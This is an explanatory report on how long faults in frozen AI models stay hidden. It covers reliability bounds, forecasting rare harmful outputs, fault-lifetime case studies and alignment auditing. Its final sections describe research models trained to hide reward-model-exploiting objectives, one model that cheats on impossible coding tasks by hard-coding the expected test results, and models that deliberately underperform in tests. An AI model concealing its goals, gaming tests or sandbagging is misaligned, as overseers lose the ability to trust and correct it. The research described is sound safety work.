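Suppose the version from the example has 1,000 faults. After its first 1.8 billion queries, faults that have never appeared cause at most one failure in 4.9 million queries on average. That is about two a day at 10 million queries a day, or one every 16 months at 10,000. The developer cannot use this bound to predict when a particular fault will appear, or whether it ever will.

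Bishop and Bloomfield assume that developers detect and correct every fault as soon as it causes a failure, so their bound applies to the software's whole failure rate, which falls as people use it. In a frozen model, faults stay in the weights after they appear, so the whole failure rate does not fall, and the bound covers only the faults that have not yet appeared. If one of the 1,000 faults causes a failure once in 10,000 queries, then at 10 million queries a day it will appear almost immediately and go on to cause about 1,000 failures a day.

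In the example, people also fail to recognise most failures. If they recognise each one with probability *d*, the same derivation gives a limit of *N* ÷ (e × *d* × *t*) for failures from unrecognised faults. With *d* = 0.01, the limit is one failure in 49,000 queries, 100 times as high as if they recognised every failure. Bishop and Bloomfield find the same effect in systems that are hard to diagnose, where the limit rises by a factor of 100 if a fault has to cause 100 failures before engineers can identify it.

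The rate at which people report new faults is *d* times the rate of failures from unrecognised faults, so it is at most *N* ÷ (e × *t*), whatever *d* is. A developer who receives few reports of new faults cannot tell from that alone whether users recognise most failures or hardly any.

The bound agreed reasonably well with data from ordinary software. Bishop and Bloomfield compared it with failures in three experimental programs with 31 faults between them, and most intervals between failures were longer than the predicted minimum. Telephone switching equipment was sometimes more than ten times as reliable as the bound required. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every fault has the worst possible probability, 1 ÷ *t*. Bishop and Bloomfield's later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, derives a less pessimistic bound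 by assuming that the faults' failure rates follow a log-normal distribution.

For language models, the main difficulty is estimating *N*, the number of faults. Engineers can estimate it for ordinary software from the amount of code, but there is no comparable method for weights, and it is not clear how to count faults in them. The bound is more useful for showing the effect of usage, since it falls to a tenth when usage grows tenfold.

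### Adams's data on very rare faults

The best-known measurements of rare faults come from Edward Adams's 1984 paper on design errors in IBM software. According to Ladkin, Adams used customers' reports from 1975 to 1980, and a third of them concerned faults that would cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years (60,000 months) of operation. Littlewood gives a higher share, writing that more than 60% of the faults were "5000-year" bugs. Very rare faults were a large part of what customers found by either figure. Ladkin and Littlewood may have used different cutoffs, or one may have counted reports and the other faults.

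Customers could find such faults because many of them ran the same software. If 5,000 computers run a program, a fault that appears once in 5,000 years on each computer appears about once a year somewhere, although an individual customer would almost certainly never see it.

Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, use Adams's data to explain why large systems become reliable so slowly. Among the rarer faults, each tenfold range of failure rates contains roughly the same number of faults. For example, about as many fail once in 100 to 1,000 years as once in 1,000 to 10,000 years. Each tenfold increase in total use therefore reveals about as many new faults as the previous one did.

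If a language model's faults were distributed in this way, the version that has already handled 1.8 billion queries would have to handle another 16.2 billion to reveal the next batch. That would take about four and a half years at 10 million queries a day, or 4,400 years at 10,000 a day. Many faults would remain, but ordinary use would hardly ever expose a new one.

It is unclear whether language models follow this pattern. Adams's data include only faults that somebody reported, and they come from mainframe software of the 1970s. The data have been hard to replace because fault studies seldom record how much people used the software. Derek Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the dataset tiny but one of the few public ones with usage data, which IBM had because it charged customers by machine usage. Without published query counts, outsiders cannot repeat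 Adams's analysis for language models.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A test in which nothing goes wrong contains more information than the rule of three uses. A model may give an acceptable answer to every prompt but come much closer to a bad one on some prompts than on others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use these differences to predict how a model will behave in a deployment much larger than the test.

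They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a random answer to it shows the behaviour in question, such as instructions for making a poison. The average over all queries is the *p* of the waiting-time formula. The forecast itself concerns the most dangerous queries:

1. The developer draws a sample of, say, 1,000 queries and estimates the elicitation probability of each.
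2. The developer converts each probability into a score, −ln(−ln(probability)), which rises with the probability.
3. For the ten highest scores, the developer plots the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fits a straight line.
4. The developer extends the line to a much smaller share, such as one query in 100,000, and converts the score found there back into a probability.

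The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. For many distributions, the highest values in a large sample approach one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, whose tail forms a straight line on this plot.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. On the straight line, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, which gives probabilities of 10^−4.5 for the worst in 10,000 and about 10^−3.4 for the worst in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries is therefore forecast to produce the behaviour in about one answer in 2,400, although no answer in the test was likely to show it.

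In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries.

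The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The line depends on only ten queries, so an unlucky sample can change its slope a lot.

Most of these forecasts also concerned the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but excludes other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a key term. The forecasts in this experiment were more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. They correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half in 75% of cases.

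The experiments also showed that a large deployment can be risky even if no single query is. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing the instructions, there is a 63% chance that at least one does.

Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than their samples. They think the method could be extended to billions of queries, but checking those forecasts against the true values would take too much computation. They also assume that users send the same kinds of queries as the testers and do not adapt their queries to the model's answers.

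The method is also limited for latent faults because the developer has to name the behaviour in advance and have a way to recognise it. The method could predict how often the dosing model confuses micrograms with milligrams, but only after somebody has thought to check units. It may therefore be most useful for old versions when somebody has just found a fault in a newer one.

### Measuring very small probabilities

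Estimating an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by ordinary sampling takes tens of thousands of answers per query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this number with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They alter the model's intermediate values so that it produces harmful answers more often. They then sample answers from this unsafe copy and correct for the change by weighting each harmful answer:

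weight = probability of the answer in the original model ÷ probability in the unsafe copy

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 answers from the unsafe copy are harmful, and that each was 2,000 times as likely there as in the original model. Each harmful answer then gets a weight of 1/2,000, so the weights add up to 0.1. Dividing by the 1,000 answers gives an estimated rate of one harmful answer in 10,000 for the original. Sampling 1,000 answers directly from the original would most likely have found no harmful ones.

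In tests on open-weight models, this method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for similar accuracy. It makes Jones and colleagues' approach more realistic because a developer can estimate the probability of any harmful answer rather than of one fixed sentence.

Angell and colleagues also measured how often a test misses harmful behavior when it checks only one answer per request. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable token. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

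Another model judged whether the answers were harmful, and with so many answers, even rare errors by the judge matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would make 63% of the requests appear to have a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than this, at least on Olmo's answers, but some of the increase may still come from false alarms.

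The wording of a request greatly affected the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3, an xAI model, rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was less than one in a million, but for one of the rephrased versions it was 19%. A developer who tests only one wording can therefore greatly underestimate how often users will see the failure.

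Finally, Angell and colleagues used the estimates for 30% of these rephrased requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first, and the random split could put rephrasings of the same request in both. The researchers studied only single questions and models that do not reason before answering. Importance sampling also requires access to the model's weights.

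### Where the assumptions fail

The waiting-time formula assumes that queries are independent and equally likely to contain the trigger. But one application may send the same prompt thousands of times a day with only a name or number changed. A million queries a day will not expose the "mcg" fault if no application handles Portuguese prescriptions, while a single hospital that does send them may see the failure every week when all other customers see nothing. Such concentrated traffic can have the same average *p* as traffic from varied users, but the time to the first failure is much less predictable. Repeated failures at one hospital may also be easier to recognise than isolated failures at many, which would raise *d*.

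Changes in how people use a version can make past experience a poor guide. Bishop and Bloomfield consider software with several modes of use, each with its own faults. When users enter a new mode, *t* for that mode is zero, however much they have used the others. In their data on telephone switching equipment, failures became more frequent when operators installed new switches, apparently because the new switches had different configurations or patterns of use. A company that connects a 2023 chat model to its email likewise starts with almost no experience of how the model handles emails.

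Brady and colleagues describe a similar pattern in their own software development work. A team of testers usually finds bugs quickly at first and then fewer and fewer, but when the software passes to another tester, important bugs often turn up again quite quickly. They conclude that several testers should work in parallel rather than one after another. New users with unfamiliar tasks could likewise expose faults in an old model version.

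Deliberate search is the biggest exception, because someone who chooses inputs to make the model fail does not have to wait for the trigger to occur by chance. Testers can therefore find glitch tokens with little effort. A tester who tries 25 wordings of a request may also find one that fails thousands of times as often as the original.

Jones and colleagues point out that a search can also mislead. Optimising a prompt to produce a behaviour may find examples so rare that no user would ever send them, and may miss common ones if it searches among the wrong inputs. They tried using their forecasts to direct a search, by predicting whether a cheap model or a more capable, expensive one would write the more effective attack on a fixed budget. The predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer, and 79% of the time when the difference was large.

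An attacker who finds a trigger recognises the failure immediately but has good reason not to report it. The version may then fail often while *d* stays close to zero, and the fault remains latent for everyone else.

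## How long have faults gone unnoticed in practice?

Without published query counts, nobody can calculate how long the faults in a particular model will stay hidden. Researchers can instead measure how long known faults took to find. This is easiest for ordinary software, because developers keep a history of every change to the code. For AI models, only a few cases have known dates.

### Lifetimes of software bugs

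OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that tests open-source programs by fuzzing, or running them on automatically generated inputs until one causes a crash or other misbehavior. In *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023) used code history to trace about 8,000 bugs found by the service from the change that fixed each one back to the change that had most likely introduced it. The median time between the two changes was 324 days, and 41% of the bugs lasted more than a year. Half of the fixes came within two days of the service detecting the bug, so a typical bug went unnoticed for most of the time it existed.

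An earlier study of the same service, *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021), found a very different median time to detection, five days, according to Keller and colleagues. The study used the service's own records of when each failure began. When OSS-Fuzz finds an input that causes a failure, it searches the program's recent changes for the point where the failure started. The figures probably differ because these records don't reach far enough back. In Keller and colleagues' data, 47% of the bugs were older than the project's first OSS-Fuzz report.

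Keller and colleagues compare their result with a 2017 study by Li and Paxson, who took the median bug lifetime in each project and then the median of those values. This came to 438 days for security bugs and longer for other bugs. The equivalent figure for OSS-Fuzz is 303.5 days. Keller and colleagues conclude that fuzzing has helped shorten bug lifetimes. But the two studies also cover different kinds of bugs, since fuzzers mostly find ones that cause a crash or another obvious error.

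The longest estimate comes from GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021), which covers the year to September 2020. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, found that a vulnerability typically went undetected for 218 weeks, or just over four years, before its disclosure. GitHub acknowledges that its method probably overstates the time, because security notices often list every version before the fix as affected, and it counted all of them. For example, if a developer introduced a flaw in version 3.9 and fixed it in version 4.0, but the notice listed "all versions before 4.0", GitHub would count from version 1.0.

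| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Le Goues | Point where OSS-Fuzz places the start of the failure | Detection | 5 days |
| Keller and colleagues | Change that probably introduced the bug | Fix | 324 days |
| Li and Paxson, security bugs | Introduction of the bug | Fix | 438 days |
| GitHub | Earliest version that may be affected | Disclosure | 218 weeks |

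None of these figures is strictly a detection time, measured from release to first report. Keller and colleagues counted from when a developer changed the code, and some of the bugs may never have reached a released version.

### The long tail

Fault lifetimes vary widely around the medians. In *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories*, Callaghan, van der Spuy and Fischer (2025) studied 16 open-source Java and Python projects. They dated each fault from the oldest version in which they could reproduce it, which underestimates its age. Developers fixed many faults on the day they appeared, but some lasted for years. The study grouped lifetimes into ranges that double in length. Among faults not fixed the same day, the most common range was 256 to 512 days in the Java projects and 128 to 256 days in the Python ones.

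If every fault had the same chance of being found on any given day, the lifetimes would follow an exponential curve. Callaghan and colleagues fitted such a curve and found that it predicts too few long-lived faults. One likely reason is that some faults are much easier to find than others, as the calculations in the previous section assumed.

Suppose half of a program's faults take 10 days to find on average and the other half take 1,000 days. The overall average is 505 days, yet people find half of the faults within 34 days. After five years, 8% of the faults are still hidden, whereas a single exponential curve with the same average would leave less than 3%. Although people find a typical fault quickly, nearly all the faults still present in an old release are from the group that takes 1,000 days on average to find.

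A fault can also survive in code that developers have just examined. In *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 26 cases in which a security fix for the Linux kernel was incomplete or introduced a new flaw. Most of the mistakes were found within 50 to 200 days, but one took 1,564 days. In that case, a developer had set the same variable twice and left another, whose name differed by one character, without a value, so the kernel could leak data from its memory.

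### A four-year-old flaw in Zcash

Zcash is a cryptocurrency that lets people make payments without revealing the amount or the parties. In May 2022 its developers introduced Orchard, a system for private payments. On 29 May 2026, the security researcher Taylor Hornby found a flaw in Orchard that would have let someone create unlimited counterfeit coins. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that the flaw had been there from the start and had escaped years of scrutiny by expert cryptographers.

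A private payment comes with a mathematical proof that it follows the rules, and the network accepts any payment whose proof passes a set of checks. *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, written by the developers who coordinated the repair, explains that one step multiplied a number by a base value, but no check ensured that this base was the correct one. A forger could therefore use a different value and still pass. Ordinary payments always used the correct value, so normal use would not have exposed the flaw.

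Hornby found the flaw with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before. He had been looking for flaws in Zcash with AI tools since April, when the organisation Shielded Labs hired him to do this. The timing suggests that the new model helped, but the comparison isn't clean, because Hornby is an expert on Zcash, used software he had built to direct the model and was reviewing exactly the part of the code that contained the flaw. Wilcox and colleagues do not report whether an older model would have found it under the same conditions.

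OSS-Fuzz provides broader evidence that a new search tool exposes old faults. The number of bugs it found per month declined over time in 95% of projects, but that share fell to 52% when Keller and colleagues excluded bugs older than the project's first report. Much of the decline therefore came from the tool working through a backlog of old bugs. A new tool for testing AI models could likewise reveal many old faults quickly, if someone runs it on the old versions.

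Someone may have discovered the flaw before it was first reported. The developers found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, but according to Wilcox and colleagues, Orchard's privacy makes it impossible to rule this out cryptographically. If a thief found the flaw in 2024 and kept quiet, the detection time would still be four years, even though the thief could have exploited the flaw for two of them.

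### A losing strategy in KataGo

KataGo, a program published in 2019, plays the board game Go far better than any human. Many professionals and amateurs use it to practise and to analyse games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that a weak player with the right strategy can beat it almost every time.

Researchers trained a second network, the adversary, by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo's strongest network. The adversary started from random weights, learned only from its own moves, and could query the KataGo network for its response to any position. This method works well against a frozen version because the opponent never adapts.

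The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented such passes and trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

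The adversary lost to amateurs, but with this cyclic strategy it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, used it to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited either weakness before. In terms of the waiting-time formula, the trigger was extremely rare because KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and neither it nor its human opponents had any reason to play so strangely. To find the strategy, the researchers used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training.

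It is uncertain how long KataGo's weakness to the cyclic strategy went unnoticed. Wang and colleagues published the first version of their paper in November 2022, and by mid-December KataGo's developers were training new networks against the strategy. If KataGo's first networks already had the weakness, it went unnoticed for up to 47 months. But the network that Wang and colleagues attacked was the newest at the time, and they do not give its release date.

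KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of the training games from positions where the cyclic strategy was under way. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a network released in May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo searched much more deeply before each move. The wins still relied on a ring of stones, so the new training had made the weakness harder to exploit but had not removed it.

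### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a US maker of hospital records software, offers a model that warns staff which patients are likely to develop it. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reports an area under the curve of 0.63. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, and random guessing would give 0.5.

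Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The review combined three independent studies, with more than 900,000 patients or stays in total, and got 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results ranged across hospitals from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

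Whether this counts as a fault depends on the standard. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a study author says that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used a definition they considered more meaningful for patients. The model may have performed as Epic described but still have been a poor guide for doctors.

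Unlike KataGo's errors, the Epic model's were common but hard to recognise individually, because doctors expect any warning system to miss some patients and raise some false alarms. Finding the weakness required comparing thousands of predictions with the patients' outcomes. Any hospital with enough records could have done this, but according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

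HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the Michigan data cover December 2018 to October 2019. The study came out on 21 June 2021. If the model was already in use when the data begin, at least 30 months passed between its release and the study's publication.

Epic has since developed a second version, which reached between 0.82 and 0.92 in a test of 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems. It still raised many false alarms, and its performance again varied between hospitals. The two versions' figures may not be directly comparable, because some researchers judge a model by each patient's highest score and others by every prediction.

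### Detection times for AI models

The table combines these two cases with those from earlier sections. Dates are approximate where the sources give only a year or month.

| Fault | Affected version released | First report | Detection time in months | Found by | Already replaced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens in GPT-2 | 2019 | Feb 2023 | 37 to 49 | Outside researchers and users | Yes |
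| Cyclic weakness in KataGo | 2019 or later | Nov or Dec 2022 | Up to 47 | Outside researchers | No |
| Weak predictions of the Epic sepsis model | Dec 2018 or earlier | Jun 2021 | At least 30 | Hospital researchers | No |
| Glitch token " davidjl" in GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | Jun 2023 | About 3 | A programmer | Unclear, successor released the same month |
| Training error in Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | Apr 2026 | At most about 2 | Developer | No |
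| Glitch tokens in DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | Jan 2025 | About 1 | A hobbyist | No |
| Goblin habit in GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | Nov or Dec 2025 | About 1 | Users and staff | Probably not |

The Claude entry is an error in training that may not have left a fault in the model.

Only GPT-2 had clearly been replaced when someone found the fault. GPT-3, which many people were still working with, used the same vocabulary, so the old version was not the only reason for the discovery. The table therefore contains no clear example of a fault that existed only in a superseded version and was found after the replacement. Such faults may be rare, or perhaps nobody looks for them or publishes them.

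The three longest times are for models from 2019 or so, while the times for models from late 2024 onwards are a couple of months at most. A model released in November 2025 cannot yet have a fault that took 40 months to find, so the shorter times don't show that people now find faults faster in general. For glitch tokens, faster detection does explain part of the difference, because testers now know what to look for.

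### Why the cases have no meaningful average

The table omits faults that nobody has found, which have the longest detection times, so it can make typical detection times look much shorter than they are. In the previous section, a fault with an expected wait of 1,000 days had a 31% chance of being reported within a year. If a version has many such faults and the provider retires it after a year, the faults reported by then will have taken 171 days on average. Anyone who relied on those reports would underestimate the true average by a factor of almost six.

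Medical researchers face a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They can correct for it because they know how many patients they have and how long they have followed each one, but nobody knows how many undiscovered faults a model has.

The same problem can create a false trend. Liu and colleagues observed that the time between an incomplete Linux fix and its correction had shortened over the years, and concluded that developers now notice such mistakes sooner. But they finished their work in August 2022, so a mistake from January 2021 could appear in their data only if someone had found it within 20 months, while a mistake from 2005 could have taken up to 17 years to find. Developers may have become faster, but the measured time would have fallen even if they hadn't.

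Faults that are hard to reproduce are also underrepresented in the 324-day median. OSS-Fuzz doesn't report a failure it can't reproduce unless the failure occurs very often. Of the hard-to-reproduce bugs it did report, 86% were still unfixed when Ding and Le Goues collected their data. Keller and colleagues could calculate a lifetime only for bugs whose fix they could identify, so their median leaves out most of these bugs. Language models probably have many faults of this kind.

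Striking cases get more attention than dull ones. A fault that went unnoticed for four years makes a good story, while a company may correct a week-old fault without telling anyone. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, keeps a public list of AI incidents that includes the Zcash flaw twice. The first entry, *AI Uncovers Critical Zcash Vulnerability, Triggers Crypto Market Crash*, dates from 5 June 2026, and the second, *AI Uncovers Critical Zcash Vulnerability, Triggers Market Turmoil*, from the following day. They give different figures for the fall in the currency's price, nearly 38% and over 30%. Someone who averaged detection times from such a list could count the same four years twice.

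The researchers also did not pick these models at random from all AI models. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to beat, and the Michigan researchers chose a model that hundreds of hospitals used.

Finally, the date of publication often has to stand in for the date of discovery. The Michigan data ended 20 months before the study appeared. The researchers must have recognised the model's weakness between those dates, but outsiders know only when they published. By contrast, the public learned of the Zcash flaw within about a week of its discovery. OSS-Fuzz normally keeps a bug report private until 30 days after the fix, or for 90 days if there is no fix. Figures measured to the publication date therefore combine the time needed to find a fault with the time taken to report it.

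The missing faults make the recorded average too short, while the preference for striking cases and the use of publication dates tend to make it too long. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### A register of versions and faults

A better estimate would need a register that links a list of model versions to a list of faults. The list of versions has to include those with no known faults, because otherwise nobody could tell a sound version from an unexamined one.

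| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Snapshot name, with dates of release, replacement and retirement | Shows how long people could have found a fault before and after the replacement |
| Base model, tokenizer and any reused training data | Points to other versions that may share a fault |
| Queries per month, and the tests run on the version with their dates | Separates versions that few people use from versions that nobody tests |
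| One identifier for each fault | Prevents double counting |
| First and last affected version, confirmed by running the trigger on each | Fixes the start of the clock |
| Dates of recognition, first report and disclosure | Separates finding a fault from publishing it |
| Who found the fault, and how | Distinguishes chance discoveries from deliberate searches |

The notice on the Zcash flaw shows what the entry for affected versions could look like. For one of the network's two main programs, it names the first and last affected versions, 5.0.0 and 6.12.3. For the other, it covers every version below 4.5.1, the kind of wording that led GitHub to overestimate.

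With such a register, researchers could compare how often people find faults before and after a version is replaced. Suppose it covers 20 versions that spent a combined 200 months in service before replacement and 300 months after it. If people found 40 faults in the first period and 6 in the second, the rate fell from 0.2 to 0.02 faults a month. Without the query counts, it would seem that people had almost stopped finding faults. But if use had fallen to a hundredth of its earlier level, faults found per query would have risen tenfold.

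The register would still contain only known faults. Two teams could estimate the number of unknown ones by searching the same version independently. If one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15 and 6 are on both lists, the second team found 30% of the first team's faults. If its 15 faults are also 30% of all the faults, there are about 50 in total. The teams found 29 different faults, so about 21 remain unknown. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. The estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy faults and miss the hard ones.

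A register would depend on people reporting what they find, and software developers have had mixed results with this. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list is a public record of security flaws, but Ding and Le Goues found that people rarely added the vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz discovered. For a hosted AI model, the provider would also have to disclose query counts and keep old versions usable so that testers could check which ones have a fault.

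KataGo meets the second condition, because its developers publish networks from its entire training history. Wang and colleagues tried their cyclic adversary on two earlier networks. It worked well against one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a still earlier one. The older of the two may still have the same kind of weakness but require slightly different moves to exploit it. To find out, someone would have to train a new adversary against it, which anyone with enough computing power can do.

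## Why is it hard to find a fault by inspecting the model itself?

Nobody can read a large model's weights the way a programmer reads code. If inspectors could, they could look for rare faults without waiting for a user to send the trigger, because a fault is in the weights from the end of training. KataGo's weights are public, but researchers found its cyclic weakness without having to understand them.

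### Code and weights

Suppose an ordinary program converts doses with a table of units, and one line of the table gives "mcg" the value for milligrams. A programmer can find this line without running the program, see why it is wrong and correct it without affecting the other units. This is how Huo and colleagues found the fault in their test harness. Reading code doesn't always work. Experts missed the four-year-old flaw in Zcash, but they could at least follow what each step of the code did.

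The hypothetical dosing model has no such line. It answers a question about a prescription by calculating with billions of weights, most of which also help produce its answers about football or tax law. Reading eight billion weights at one per second would take about 250 years. A value such as 0.0173 would still mean nothing on its own, because a training algorithm set it and nobody wrote down what it does.

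Access to the weights may add little even for a tiny network. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, describe two neural networks that predict how stroke patients will fare, each with at most about 2,000 weights. The descriptions accounted for 94.7% of the variation in the networks' predictions when GPT-6 Astra could only query the networks, and 95.1% when the weights were available.

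### What interpretability methods look for

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its answers. Many of their methods involve studying activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for every token. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes a common hypothesis that each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern in these numbers.

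Researchers measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the concept's pattern and adding up the results. Suppose a layer had only three activations, and the pattern for "medicine" were (0.6, 0.8, 0). A text about aspirin that produced the activations (2, 1, 0) would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, while a text about football that produced (0, 0, 3) would score 0.

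A model represents more concepts than a layer has activations, so real patterns overlap and are harder to find. A common tool for separating them is a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each list of activations from a few of them. Researchers, or another language model, then label each feature according to the texts that activate it. They can check a label by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations and seeing whether the output changes as expected.

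A feature's label names a concept but doesn't show what the model does with it. When the dosing model reads "mcg" in a Portuguese prescription, features for "medicine", "microgram" and "milligram" might all be active. If they are also active when it reads an English prescription correctly, they don't reveal the confusion. The dictionary may also have no feature for the abbreviation. Glitch tokens are easier to spot inside a model because their embeddings have a recognisable pattern, but a confusion between units probably has no such pattern.

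### The hidden objective game

Researchers test these methods in auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and to hide this. For example, it might recommend a film nobody had asked about because, according to its training documents, reward models favour such answers. Three of the four human teams discovered the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

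In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same task to AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts and often fixated on an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to success. But Anthropic had used this task to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

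Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same kind of objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Two unusual ways of prompting had revealed something about the original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but both failed almost completely on the Llama model.

They also used a sparse autoencoder to look inside the model and found a feature that was active when the model recommended films, encouraged people to vote or wrote numbers with unnecessary decimal places. This suggests that the model had linked these habits internally. In the original Llama model, however, the feature was active mainly on technical text, such as chemistry terms. The researchers knew which habits they had planted, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't.

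### AuditBench

One game with one model cannot show which methods work in general. AuditBench, published in February 2026, therefore contains 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour with example conversations in some models and with documents describing it in others, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

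The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could chat with the model and, in most trials, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool in addition to chat | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text from many varied openings | No | 58.0% |
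| Writing the user's next message in many varied conversations | No | 53.2% |
| Completing answers that begin with words chosen by the auditor, for many varied prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all had another model generate a wide range of prompts. They only need query access, although the provider has to allow these unusual queries. Interpretability tools helped with some models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the group that was easiest to audit. On models with the stronger training against confession, the auditor did slightly worse with interpretability tools than with chat alone.

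One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. When the auditor could only chat with the model, it discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. When a sparse autoencoder highlighted features for regulation and criticism of governments, the auditor succeeded in 8. But it succeeded in 15 when it could choose the opening words of the model's answers to many varied prompts.

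Useful evidence from inside a model doesn't always lead to the right conclusion. Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, which were closely related to the cheating. But the auditor, Haiku 4.5, asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger auditor might have made better use of the clue.

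Querying a model can also fail to reveal a fault. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gave auditors five models, two of which deliberately underperformed in tests, along with an unmodified model for comparison. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report that queries alone were not enough to identify the two. This case is difficult because a deliberately wrong answer can look the same as an honest mistake.

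### Finding planted flaws in small models

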